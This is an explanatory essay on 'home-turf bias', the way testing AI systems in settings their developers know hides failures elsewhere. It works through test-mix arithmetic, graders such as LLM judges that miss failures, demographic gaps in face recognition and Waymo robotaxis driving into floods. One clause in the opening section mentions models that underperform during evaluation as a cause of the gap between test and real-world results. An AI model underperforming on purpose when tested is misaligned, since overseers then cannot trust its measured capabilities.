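# Home-turf bias: when AI is tested in the environments its developers know

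## What home-turf bias is and how it hides failures

MIT researchers trained models to diagnose illness from chest X-rays at one hospital, then tested them on X-rays from a second. Some of the models that did best at the first hospital were the worst models for up to 75% of patients at the second, although the average over all patients there still looked good. Jarvis reports these results in the MIT News article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

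Home-turf bias is the error in judging an AI system's reliability that comes from testing it in settings its developers know. A setting can be a place, a language, a workflow or a population. Home settings are those the developer's tests cover well, and away settings are those they cover thinly or not at all. Which settings count as home depends on who built the system. The home setting for the X-ray models was a single hospital, while English is an away setting for a company that tests everything in Mandarin.

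"Home-turf bias" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Researchers in several fields have studied parts of the problem under other names. Social scientists study external validity, or whether a result holds for people, settings, treatments and outcomes other than those in the study, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies that definition to AI. Machine-learning researchers study distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it encounters in use. Software engineers use an operational profile, a list of what users do with a program and how often. Sociologists of technology have described designers who treat themselves as the typical user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader term, "evaluation gap", for any mismatch between results before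 release and performance in the real world. That gap also has causes unrelated to developers' familiarity with the test environment, such as models that underperform during evaluation.

A test suite is the fixed set of cases a developer uses to score a system before release. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. External validation means testing a model on data from a site or population not used in building it. The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive itself. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat that domain as part of any safety claim about the vehicle. Claiming that a vehicle is safe in snow, for example, requires more evidence than a good record on dry suburban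 roads.

### Performance gaps and hidden gaps

If a system does worse in an away setting than at home, there is a performance gap. If the developer's tests do not show that it does worse, there is also a hidden gap. A developer who tests a speech recogniser on two dialects, finds that it makes five times as many mistakes on one of them and publishes both figures has a performance gap and nothing hidden. Buyers can decide what to do about it. Home-turf bias concerns the hidden gap, so evidence that a system did badly somewhere unfamiliar does not settle the matter. Three questions apply to every case:

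1. Did the system do worse in the away setting?
2. Would the developer's tests have shown it?
3. Was the cause the developer's familiarity with home, or is the away setting harder for anyone?

A count of failures alone can't even show whether the system did worse, because a system that drives more miles or serves more people has more chances to fail. Lin and colleagues make this point about the US rules for reporting automated vehicle crashes, under which companies report incidents without the mileage needed to calculate rates.

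Whether the developer's tests would have shown the problem depends on how closely home and away performance move together. Often, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, a pattern machine-learning researchers call "accuracy on the line". Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on when this pattern doesn't hold. One of their examples is a set of lung images in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model can score well on these images by detecting the tube. It will then miss patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube yet, and more testing on images from the same source may never reveal the mistake.

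Salaudeen also led the MIT study of chest X-rays. He trained thousands of models on data from one setting, then wrote an algorithm that searched data from a second setting for cases on which the models that did best in the first setting did worst. Such cases made up between 6% and 75% of the new data, depending on the dataset. Because the algorithm searches for these failures, 75% is better read as a worst case than as what a hospital should expect. The team also separated out the cases that models got wrong most often, to avoid confusing misleading cues with images that are simply hard to classify.

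That precaution bears on the hardest of the three questions, the one about cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to take a performance drop apart. Their example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It learned from people in West Virginia, where it is right 70% of the time, and in Maryland it is right 61% of the time. To explain the nine points they construct a shared population, made up mostly of the kinds of people who are common in both states. (They do this by training a second model to guess which state a person comes from, and giving little weight to people whom it can place with confidence.) Then they move from West Virginia to Maryland in three steps:

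- From West Virginia's population to the shared one, keeping West Virginia's outcomes. Any loss of accuracy here comes from Maryland having more of the people whom the model already found hard at home.
- From West Virginia's outcomes to Maryland's, keeping the shared population. A loss here means that people with the same demographics have different chances of being in work in the two states.
- From the shared population to Maryland's. A loss here comes from people who were rare or absent in West Virginia.

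Only the last of these is clearly a case of unfamiliarity. If the trouble comes from hard cases that were common at home, the developer had every chance to see them. A changed relationship between demographics and work falls in between. Nobody could have learned it from West Virginia, though a modest sample from Maryland might have exposed it. Cai and colleagues warn that the line between "hard at home" and "rare at home" can be somewhat arbitrary.

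A competing explanation for such drops is that the new cases are harder. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gave images a "confusion score" and found higher average scores in unfamiliar test sets than in familiar ones. This shift towards confusing images was a major source of the lost accuracy. But the score comes from the model under test and depends on cues it learned in training, such as a sea background it associates with ships. An image can therefore count as hard because of what the model learned from its home data. A cleaner check would compare the model with local experts, or with a system that a local team built, on the same cases. If they fail about as often as the model, the setting is hard for anyone.

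### The arithmetic

Suppose that the use of a system divides into settings, numbered *i*. Let *tᵢ* be the share of test cases that come from setting *i*, *dᵢ* the share of real use (deployment) that happens there, and *fᵢ* the rate at which the system fails there. Then:

measured failure rate = Σ *tᵢfᵢ*

deployed failure rate = Σ *dᵢfᵢ*

gap = Σ (*dᵢ* − *tᵢ*)*fᵢ*

The deployed rate is an old quantity in software engineering. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined a program's operational profile as its inputs together with their relative frequencies in use. They argued that if testers pick cases strictly at random from that profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate users later see. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives the same formula for image classifiers and points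 out that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set represents the profile, or, in the notation above, that *t* equals *d*.

With only two settings, the gap simplifies to (*d*<sub>away</sub> − *t*<sub>away</sub>) × (*f*<sub>away</sub> − *f*<sub>home</sub>), so there is a gap only when both factors are nonzero. A lopsided test suite doesn't distort the estimate as long as the system fails equally often everywhere, so a developer can test almost entirely at home for years without the estimate being wrong for that reason.

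Suppose 90% of a system's tests and 40% of its use take place in home environments, and it fails 5% of the time both at home and away. The overall failure rate is then 5% in both testing and use. The developer then makes repairs that cut the home failure rate to 1%. The away failure rate might stay at 5% or, more hopefully, half of the improvement might carry over and lower it to 3%.

| | Home failures | Away failures | Rate in tests | Rate in use | Gap |
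|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Repairs help only at home | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 2 points |
| Half the improvement carries over | 1% | 3% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1 point |

In the middle row, a developer who watches the test suite sees failures fall by 72%. Across all users they fall by only 32%, and for users in the away setting they do not fall. The repairs created this gap, since the mix of test cases was the same before and after. In the bottom row, the system improves for everyone, but the tests still understate the failure rate by nearly half.

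If the developer never tests the away setting, the measured rate is 1%, but the deployed rate is 0.4% plus 60% of the unknown away rate. The away rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the deployed rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 60.4%. The upper end is very unlikely, but the tests cannot rule it out. Anyone who gives a narrower range must rely on something else, such as experience with similar systems or an argument that the two settings are alike. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, asks evaluators to name the contexts and populations that their tests represent poorly, which at least tells readers where the rate is uncertain.

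Real figures can be as far apart as the invented ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, extend the operational profile to language models, where the "inputs" are kinds of task, such as coding or summarising. In their experiments OpenAI's GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, according to Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. A simple average that gives the easier set nine-tenths of the weight comes to 87.3%. For someone whose questions are four-tenths of the easier kind it comes to 69.5%. Both people are using the same model. (These weights are made up, and so were the profiles in the experiments; nobody had measured what real users ask.)

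The formula can give a gap of zero even when home and away users have very different failure rates. Suppose a suite matches real use exactly, with 40% of cases from home and 60% from away. In the middle row of the table, it would give the correct overall failure rate of 3.4%, but that figure would not show that away users meet five times as many failures as home users. The developer would also have to report the settings separately to show that difference.

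Testers sometimes make a test suite unrepresentative on purpose. Musa and Ackerman describe "testing compression", in which testers limit repetition to find failures faster. In their example the compression factor is two, so they expect half as many failures in the field as in the tests. This makes the software look worse than it is, but the testers know by how much and correct for it. Home-turf bias usually makes a system look better than it is, and usually no one has worked out a correction.

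A more basic objection is that *d* may be unknowable. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to know a program's exact operational profile before release. The problem is harder for chatbots, according to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), because what a user types next depends partly on the model's last answer. One can write down a distribution over conversations, but future conversations may not follow it. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for showing how a good score can mislead than for finding the true rate.

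### How familiarity gets in

Familiarity affects results through the choice of cases, the definition of a failure, the measuring instrument, and the direction of repairs. The choice of cases sets *t*. The definition and the instrument distort the *f* that the developer records, while repairs change the real *f*, more in some environments than in others.

The basic principle for choosing test cases, as stated in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), is to characterise a population, including "the infrequent and exceptional", before studying it. For software, the population is every scenario of use. Developers who skip this step tend to use whatever cases are easiest to get. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the usual results, including convenience samples, short artificial tasks, and participants from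 Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

Sociologists call it "I-methodology" when designers treat their own preferences and skills as those of the future user. A well-documented case is De Digitale Stad, the "Digital City" that opened in Amsterdam in January 1994 to bring the internet to the general public. To make it accessible, its founders replaced computer jargon with the metaphor of a city, offered free e-mail, and set up public terminals, including one in an old people's home. A survey that April found that 9% of its users were women. For *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn interviewed the people who built the system. The main programmer had learned the internet by exploring it, enjoyed exploring, and built a system for people who like to explore. He also merged about six software packages into it, so the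 same key did different things in different places. The author of the user's manual based it on his own experience of learning the system. None of them meant to exclude anyone, and the project's leader was a woman.

The 9% is weaker evidence against the interface than it looks, though. Most computer owners in the Netherlands at the time were men, so almost any online service would have started with few women, which is the "harder for anyone" explanation again. Rommes (2000) also reports in *Gendered User-Representations* that, in a survey of residents, women rated the first version's user-friendliness higher than men did. But that survey reached only people who had got in, so it missed anyone who gave up at the login screen. A developer who surveys only current users will miss the same group.

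Tests can also sample too narrowly in something as small as the format of a prompt. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, another old model, varied by up to 76 percentage points when researchers changed the prompt's format but not its meaning. Developers who test only in their own format learn little about how a model performs in others. The practical effect depends on which formats users type, which the experiment did not measure.

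How to define a failure is a separate choice, and it can do as much harm as a poor sample. Policy documents for the Digital City had promised access for the computer-illiterate. Rommes found that after the opening, officials called the project a big success because of the public interest in it. They counted users without asking who they were, so they did not see the absence of women as a failure. With AI systems, the choice is often how to treat an answer that is neither right nor wrong. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which language models with instruction training gave more correct answers, declined fewer questions and produced more plausible wrong answers. Whether that is progress depends on whether a user would prefer no answer to a wrong one, and a nurse may well see that differently from a programmer. In safety testing, the choice takes the form of a list of the harms,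 users and contexts that a test is meant to cover, known as a harm list.

Even with the right cases and a sensible definition, a test needs a way to decide whether each answer failed. This may be a threshold, such as the score above which a system raises an alarm, a set of labels from human experts, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Each can work well where the developer tuned it and badly elsewhere. Zhao notes that LLM judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own output, and that the people who rate a model's answers may not resemble the people who will use it.

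In the worked example, suppose that repairs have helped only at home, and that the judge catches every home failure but only two in five away failures. It then reports an away failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%, and the suite as a whole shows 1.1%. If the developer reweights the results to match real use, the figure rises to 1.6%, still less than half of the true 3.4%, because reweighting corrects the mix of cases but doesn't recover the failures the judge misses.

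*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of grading AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks, including a benchmark's own scoring and several LLM judges. A widely used evaluator could miss a serious type of failure, and the strongest judge's results changed depending on what information the researchers put in its prompt. The experiment covered two customer-service domains and models from a single vendor. It did not compare environments the developers knew with ones they didn't, so it supports only the general point that a clean score may reflect the grader as much as the system being tested.

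The remaining route is repairs, which accounts for the results in the table above. At the start, the failure rate is 5% everywhere, so 50 of 1,000 test cases fail, and 45 of those are from home. A diligent engineer working through the list will spend nine-tenths of the time on home problems, even though they make up only 20 of the 50 failures in 1,000 cases of real use. The other 30 are from away.

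Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, analysed a general version of this problem by comparing "debug testing", which looks for failures wherever the tester suspects them, with "operational testing", which runs the program on the inputs that users are expected to supply. Debug testing may well find more bugs, but if those bugs almost never cause failures in use, fixing them wastes effort and barely improves the software. Zhao illustrates this with a calculation based on a study of IBM software, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced on average once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommended that developers allocate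 their effort according to use.

Frankl and colleagues show that either method can deliver the more reliable program, depending on the case. How widely a repair helps also matters. A fix to the way a model does arithmetic probably helps in every language, while a fix to its handling of American tax forms helps mainly Americans. The bottom two rows of the table differ only in this respect, yet their test suite results are nearly the same, at 1.4% and 1.2%.

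Some users have more influence than others over what gets fixed. The Digital City's designers were so busy with technical problems that they carried out few of the residents' suggestions unless the residents did the programming themselves. Four residents, all male hackers, joined the design team on those terms.

### Why developers test at home

Much of this testing at home is sensible because it is cheap and fast. Finding out how people will use a system can take special studies, as Musa and Ackerman acknowledged while recommending them. Stanford HAI counts lower cost and shorter development time among the main attractions of standard benchmarks. *Actually, You Might Be Your User*, a Center Centre article for designers, defends asking "How would I like to use this?" as much quicker and cheaper than research on users. Its example is the software company 37signals, which built a project-management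 tool for its own projects and found millions of customers with similar needs. The article adds that there must be enough customers like the designers, and that the designers must use the product a lot themselves.

Expertise is another reason to test in familiar settings. A test is of little use if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, and developers can do this most reliably in settings they know. An engineer in Munich will notice at once when a car hesitates at a German junction for no reason, but may not know whether the same hesitation in Jakarta is a fault or appropriate driving. Frankl and colleagues make a related point about debug testing, which finds bugs efficiently only if the tester's hunches about where they lie are realistic. Developers also have records that outsiders lack. Lin and colleagues observe that the developer or operator often has the most complete data on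 how much a system has run and what was happening when it failed, and that a technically meaningful evaluation often depends on access to those data.

None of these reasons prevents a developer from asking a few people elsewhere. The Digital City's managers said they lacked the time and staff to give residents a say in the design, and that the residents were not the kind of people they hoped to attract anyway. According to Rommes, they never considered finding out what the people they did hope to attract would want.

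## Face recognition: errors that follow the developer's region

Face recognition is a useful first case because developers from many parts of the world have submitted algorithms to the same tests, on the same photographs. If some groups' faces are harder for anyone to tell apart, algorithms from everywhere should do badly on those groups, whereas algorithms from Europe should do badly on different groups than algorithms from China if familiarity matters.

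### One threshold for everyone

A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and outputs a similarity score. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. Someone whose phone doesn't recognise them can try again, but a false match in a police search can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

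Most systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, since they usually can't adjust it for the person in the photograph. To set the threshold, a vendor collects scores for many pairs of different people. For a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the vendor picks the score that only 1 in 10,000 of those pairs reaches. Suppose that people from another region have a false match rate a hundred times higher at the same threshold, or 1 in 100. If a camera compares a passer-by with a watchlist of 100 strangers from the passer-by's own group, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% for the home group and 63% for the other (treating the comparisons as independent).

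An algorithm can be fairly good on both groups and still have a hundredfold difference in false match rates. If the scores of non-matching pairs in one group follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1 in 10,000 pairs reaches is 3.7 standard deviations above the average. If the other group's curve has the same shape but is 1.4 standard deviations higher, 1 in 100 pairs reaches that threshold. Here familiarity biases the measuring instrument itself, as it can with an LLM judge.

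Common ways of testing can miss the shift. Many academic studies set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false match rate, and then compare false non-matches. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the largest public tests of these algorithms. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), they object that this method hides differences in false matches, because real systems keep the threshold fixed. They also criticise pairing people at random, since a young woman and an old man are easy to tell apart. An impostor using a stolen passport would choose one from someone of the same sex, age and origin. Pairing people that way raised the false match rate more than tenfold within each country they studied.

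### The same photographs, different developers

In an early comparison, *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, 2009) fused eight Western algorithms from an international competition into one and five East Asian algorithms into another. At the low false match rates that most security applications need, the Western algorithm did better on Caucasian faces and the East Asian algorithm on East Asian faces.

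When the researchers instead tested across all false match rates, on faces also shown to human volunteers, both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, the majority in the database, though the gap was far larger for the Western algorithm. The developer's region therefore affected the size of the difference and, at strict settings, its direction. But something also favoured Caucasian faces whoever had built the algorithm, possibly because developers in both regions had worked with mostly Caucasian collections. The human volunteers also did better on faces of their own race, though their performance varied less than the algorithms' did. Because the researchers fused thirteen algorithms into two, the experiment can't show how many individual developers fit the pattern.

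For NIST's 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots and pictures from immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

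To compare countries of birth, the team used 126 algorithms and about 195 billion pairs of different people from 24 countries. It set each algorithm's threshold on a separate collection of US mugshots, aiming for a false match rate of 0.00003, so the thresholds were also tuned to one country's photos. For pairs of people of the same sex, an algorithm from Imperial College London had a false match rate of 0.000046 when both were Polish and 0.0024 when both were Vietnamese, a fiftyfold difference.

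For most algorithms, false match rates were highest for people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. But a number of algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian faces. Grother and colleagues list those of Hikvision, Dahua, Yitu, Tencent and the Japanese company Toshiba among the East Asian algorithms that did relatively well on East Asian faces. NIST's announcement of the study contrasted these with algorithms developed in the United States, which had high false match rates for Asian, African American and native groups. NIST added in a later summary that some Chinese algorithms produce more false matches in Europe.

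This is evidence against the idea that East Asian faces are inherently more alike. If they were, developing an algorithm in Shenzhen shouldn't reduce its errors on them.

Region explains other parts of the results less well. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, although they live in the same country as many of the developers. Because they are a small population, a developer can easily have few of their faces in its data. A developer's home turf seems to be the people its data cover well, who only roughly match the population of its country.

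Women had false match rates two to five times those of men, for most algorithms and in most collections. Rates were also higher for children and old people. Developers everywhere know plenty of women, so their location can't explain the gap between women and men. Women's photographs may be harder for any algorithm to tell apart, or developers in every region may have had too few of them. NIST's results fit either explanation.

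Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false matches between groups for some algorithms when they searched a database, rather than compared two photographs. These included algorithms from Idemia in France and NEC in Japan, and NEC's was also the most accurate they had tested on many measures. The developer's region helps to predict which groups have more false matches when an algorithm has a large gap, but it is a poor guide to whether an algorithm has a large gap.

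### Training data or testing habits

NIST tested the algorithms as submitted and did not investigate causes. Training data is the obvious candidate, since a company in China can easily collect Chinese faces. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a stand-in for the racial mix of the training data, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks newer algorithms, lists under-representation in training data as one way a group's scores can shift.

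Testing could also produce this pattern. A developer who trains on faces from everywhere but checks each new version on local staff will keep the versions that work on them. An outsider who sees only the errors can't tell whether they came from this kind of testing or from narrow training data.

Some evidence suggests that testing mattered. According to Grother and colleagues, a prime incentive for developers who entered NIST's tests was to reduce false non-matches overall. False matches, which were neglected, showed much larger gaps. But part of this contrast is arithmetic. In the bell-curve example, the shift that multiplies an error rate of 1 in 10,000 by 100 multiplies an error rate of 1 in 100 by only about 18. Rare errors would therefore show larger ratios even if developers had paid equal attention to both kinds.

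The gaps have also narrowed since NIST began publishing them in detail. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes a 2022 follow-up in which bias had decreased as developers worked on it, though NIST had trouble determining by how much. Developers may well have achieved this by collecting more varied faces, in which case training data caused the gap and better testing prompted developers to fix it. That seems the most plausible explanation for the whole pattern, but it is still a guess. A cleaner experiment would train one algorithm twice, once mostly on European faces and once mostly on East Asian faces, and give both versions the same tests.

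It is also unclear how much developers knew about these differences. NIST had been giving demographic results to developers of two-photograph comparison algorithms since 2017, so anyone who entered those tests could have seen them. The 2019 study was the first to report such differences for database searches.

Large gaps remain. In its current tests of database searches, NIST searches for 654,431 people in a database of 349,746 and counts a false alarm when a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples in which the false alarm rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, the rate is no more than three times that for Eastern European women.

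The first two ratios partly reflect the size of each group in the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. False matches mostly happen between people of the same sex and origin, so a larger group offers more chances for one. Dividing by group size lowers the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. This correction is rough, since it assumes that all false matches stay within a group and rise in proportion to its size. Still, it suggests that the make-up of the database hid much of the algorithm's difficulty with West African women.

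### Police searches in Britain

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a doorbell camera image, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, using software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL photographed 401 people, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photographs. The custody photographs included equal numbers from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups.

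With no threshold, the software ranked the correct photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the database, and it did about equally well for every group. The groups differed in searches for people who were not in the database. The table gives the share of those searches that returned an innocent person.

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False alarms, White | False alarms, Asian | False alarms, Black |
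|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false alarm rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for White people. The standard error of the White rate was as large as the rate itself, so the exact ratio means little. At 0.7 the ratio was about four, but more people in every group were wrongly flagged. Reporting the ratio without the threshold can therefore make a worse setting look fairer. Comparing by race alone also hides differences by sex. At 0.8, the false alarm rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

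NPL then adjusted the mix of searches to resemble arrests (the step from *t* to *d* in the earlier arithmetic). In the balanced test at 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the wrong people at the top of the results. With the mix of arrests, they made up 9%, still well above their share of the arrests NPL counted, which was about 1%. Asian men, with 7% of those arrests, made up 27% of the wrong people, while White men, with 69%, made up 29%. NPL's database held equal numbers of each group and the real one doesn't, so the true proportions will differ again.

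Police could have looked for this problem much earlier. Cognitec had entered four algorithms in NIST's 2019 study, which advised owners to test their own systems on their own photographs. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test, police had used face searches on the database since 2013 and upgraded them in 2021, but the Home Office did not commission the test until winter 2023. Another possible explanation for the poor results is the software's age. The tested version dates from 2020, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out, and Cognitec has updated it several times since.

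Some police knew about the bias before the data protection regulator did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator complained that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Police had already raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, and the share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. After forces complained, police lowered the threshold again. The people running the system knew about the bias by then, but they disagreed about which failure mattered, and avoiding empty lists of suspects took priority over avoiding wrong names.

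The Home Office has since bought a replacement from Idemia. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same photographs and across a wide range of thresholds, the software found everyone who was in the database and raised no false alarms. At a looser threshold, with an overall false alarm rate of 5%, results showed a statistically significant difference only by age. Cognitec and Idemia are both European companies, so their region can't explain why one had a large racial gap in this test and the other had none.

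A perfect score on this test is encouraging but limited evidence. The test included 111 Black participants, and finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3% of people. The police database is also about a hundred times the size of NPL's, and many algorithms produce more false alarms when searching larger databases. Idemia's may be less affected than most, since Grother and colleagues found in 2019 that its false alarm rates barely depended on database size.

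Live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, is a harder test. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same participants, who had walked past police cameras in London. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the software recognised 89% of those on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 180,000, it raised false alerts for three participants: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. NPL judged the system equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with only three people falsely flagged, almost no difference would have been significant. At a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the differences were significant, and NPL judged the system not equitable. Location affected recognition about as much as who was walking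 past. The software recognised 93% of participants in one set of videos from Piccadilly Circus and 84% in one from Oxford Street.

Police rely on human checks to catch the errors that remain. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators didn't know a face match was only a lead that needed corroboration. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's report. The inspectors found that some users had searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. In NPL's tests of the database software, by contrast, the photographers had retaken any picture that was out of focus.

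## Waymo's robotaxis in rainier cities

Robotaxi companies have no common test like NIST's for face recognition, so outsiders learn how a driverless car handles a new city mostly from its failures there. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Waymo's reports on floods, freeway construction and school buses give dates, road types and software versions. Only the flood problem seems to come from driving in unfamiliar places.

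### Where the cars may drive

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. Phoenix gets about 7 inches of rain a year, and the two Californian cities get most of theirs in winter. By January 2026 the company was selling more than 450,000 rides a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas, according to its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) to California's Public Utilities Commission. By May it was also running in Miami and Nashville. Atlanta and Houston each get about 50 inches of rain a year and Miami more than 60, often in sudden downpours.

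In California, Waymo writes a description of its ODD and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. The Public Utilities Commission separately reviews the company's passenger safety plan. The approved description covers freeways, city streets and rural roads with any speed limit, at any hour. It also covers "all rain, fog, and other conditions" except widespread snow or ice on the road. In November 2025 the DMV expanded the territory to include San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state, but the descriptions of roads and weather did not change from March.

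The state-approved text sets the outer limit on the conditions in which Waymo's cars may drive. Within that limit, Waymo adjusts the actual operating conditions as it goes, by time of day, road feature or weather, so on a given afternoon they can be much narrower than the approved ones. The approved text permits driving in any rain, but it doesn't describe what the cars do when a foot of rainwater covers the road.

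Waymo told the commission that experience has shown its technology to be "highly transferable to new environments", and that it still validates the system before going driverless in a new area. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes a process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Such testing covers only the weather that occurs during the test period and the conditions engineers think to stage. A few months of testing in San Antonio could easily include plenty of rain but no flooded main road.

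### The flood in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to the defect report Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

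Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles in its driverless fleet. Waymo owns the vehicles, so no customers had to bring them in for repair. A recall here means a change to the software or to the conditions in which the cars run.

The car detected the water but responded wrongly. Waymo described the defect as a tendency, on higher-speed roads, to slow but not stop for a flooded lane that might be impassable. This wording suggests that Waymo's engineers had thought about floods, since the software could already recognise such a lane, but they seem to have missed the combination of deep water and a fast road.

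Why the software continued is less clear. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the failure to a decision system with no hard-stop condition for water, but Waymo's report does not give that explanation. Another possibility is that the software incorrectly weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping on a fast road, where the next car might hit the robotaxi.

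A couple of weeks later, a Waymo in Austin made the opposite mistake. It stalled on North Lamar Boulevard because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today. A robotaxi needs a threshold for how much water it will drive through, much as a face recognition system needs a threshold for what counts as a match. If the threshold is too permissive, cars end up in creeks, and if it is too cautious, they block roads that everyone else can use. Setting it well takes many examples of water close to the limit, which are hard to collect in Phoenix.

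The flood report does not show when the behaviour began, so it cannot confirm what home-turf bias would predict, that the weakness was in the software for four years while the fleet drove in mostly dry places. The recall covers equipment from March 2022 onward, but Waymo gives the same starting date in its later recall over freeway construction zones, so the date may only mark the oldest vehicles in the fleet.

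### Why weather alerts were not enough

Waymo's interim remedy was to narrow the ODD. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The effect is easiest to see by splitting the failure rate in two:

rate of driving into floods = rate of meeting flooded roads × chance of driving in on meeting one

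The remedy reduced the first factor. Nothing in Waymo's report suggests that it changed the second, though The Next Web called the remedy a software patch that had failed. Suppose that warnings arrive in time for 80% of the floods the cars would otherwise meet, and that Waymo clears the streets every time. It will then prevent 80% of the incidents, but a car that meets one of the remaining floods is as likely to drive in as before. (The 80% is invented.)

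On May 20, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck. It reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo uses those alerts to guide its operations in floods. It also monitors forecasts and live weather conditions, but these did not keep the car off the street either.

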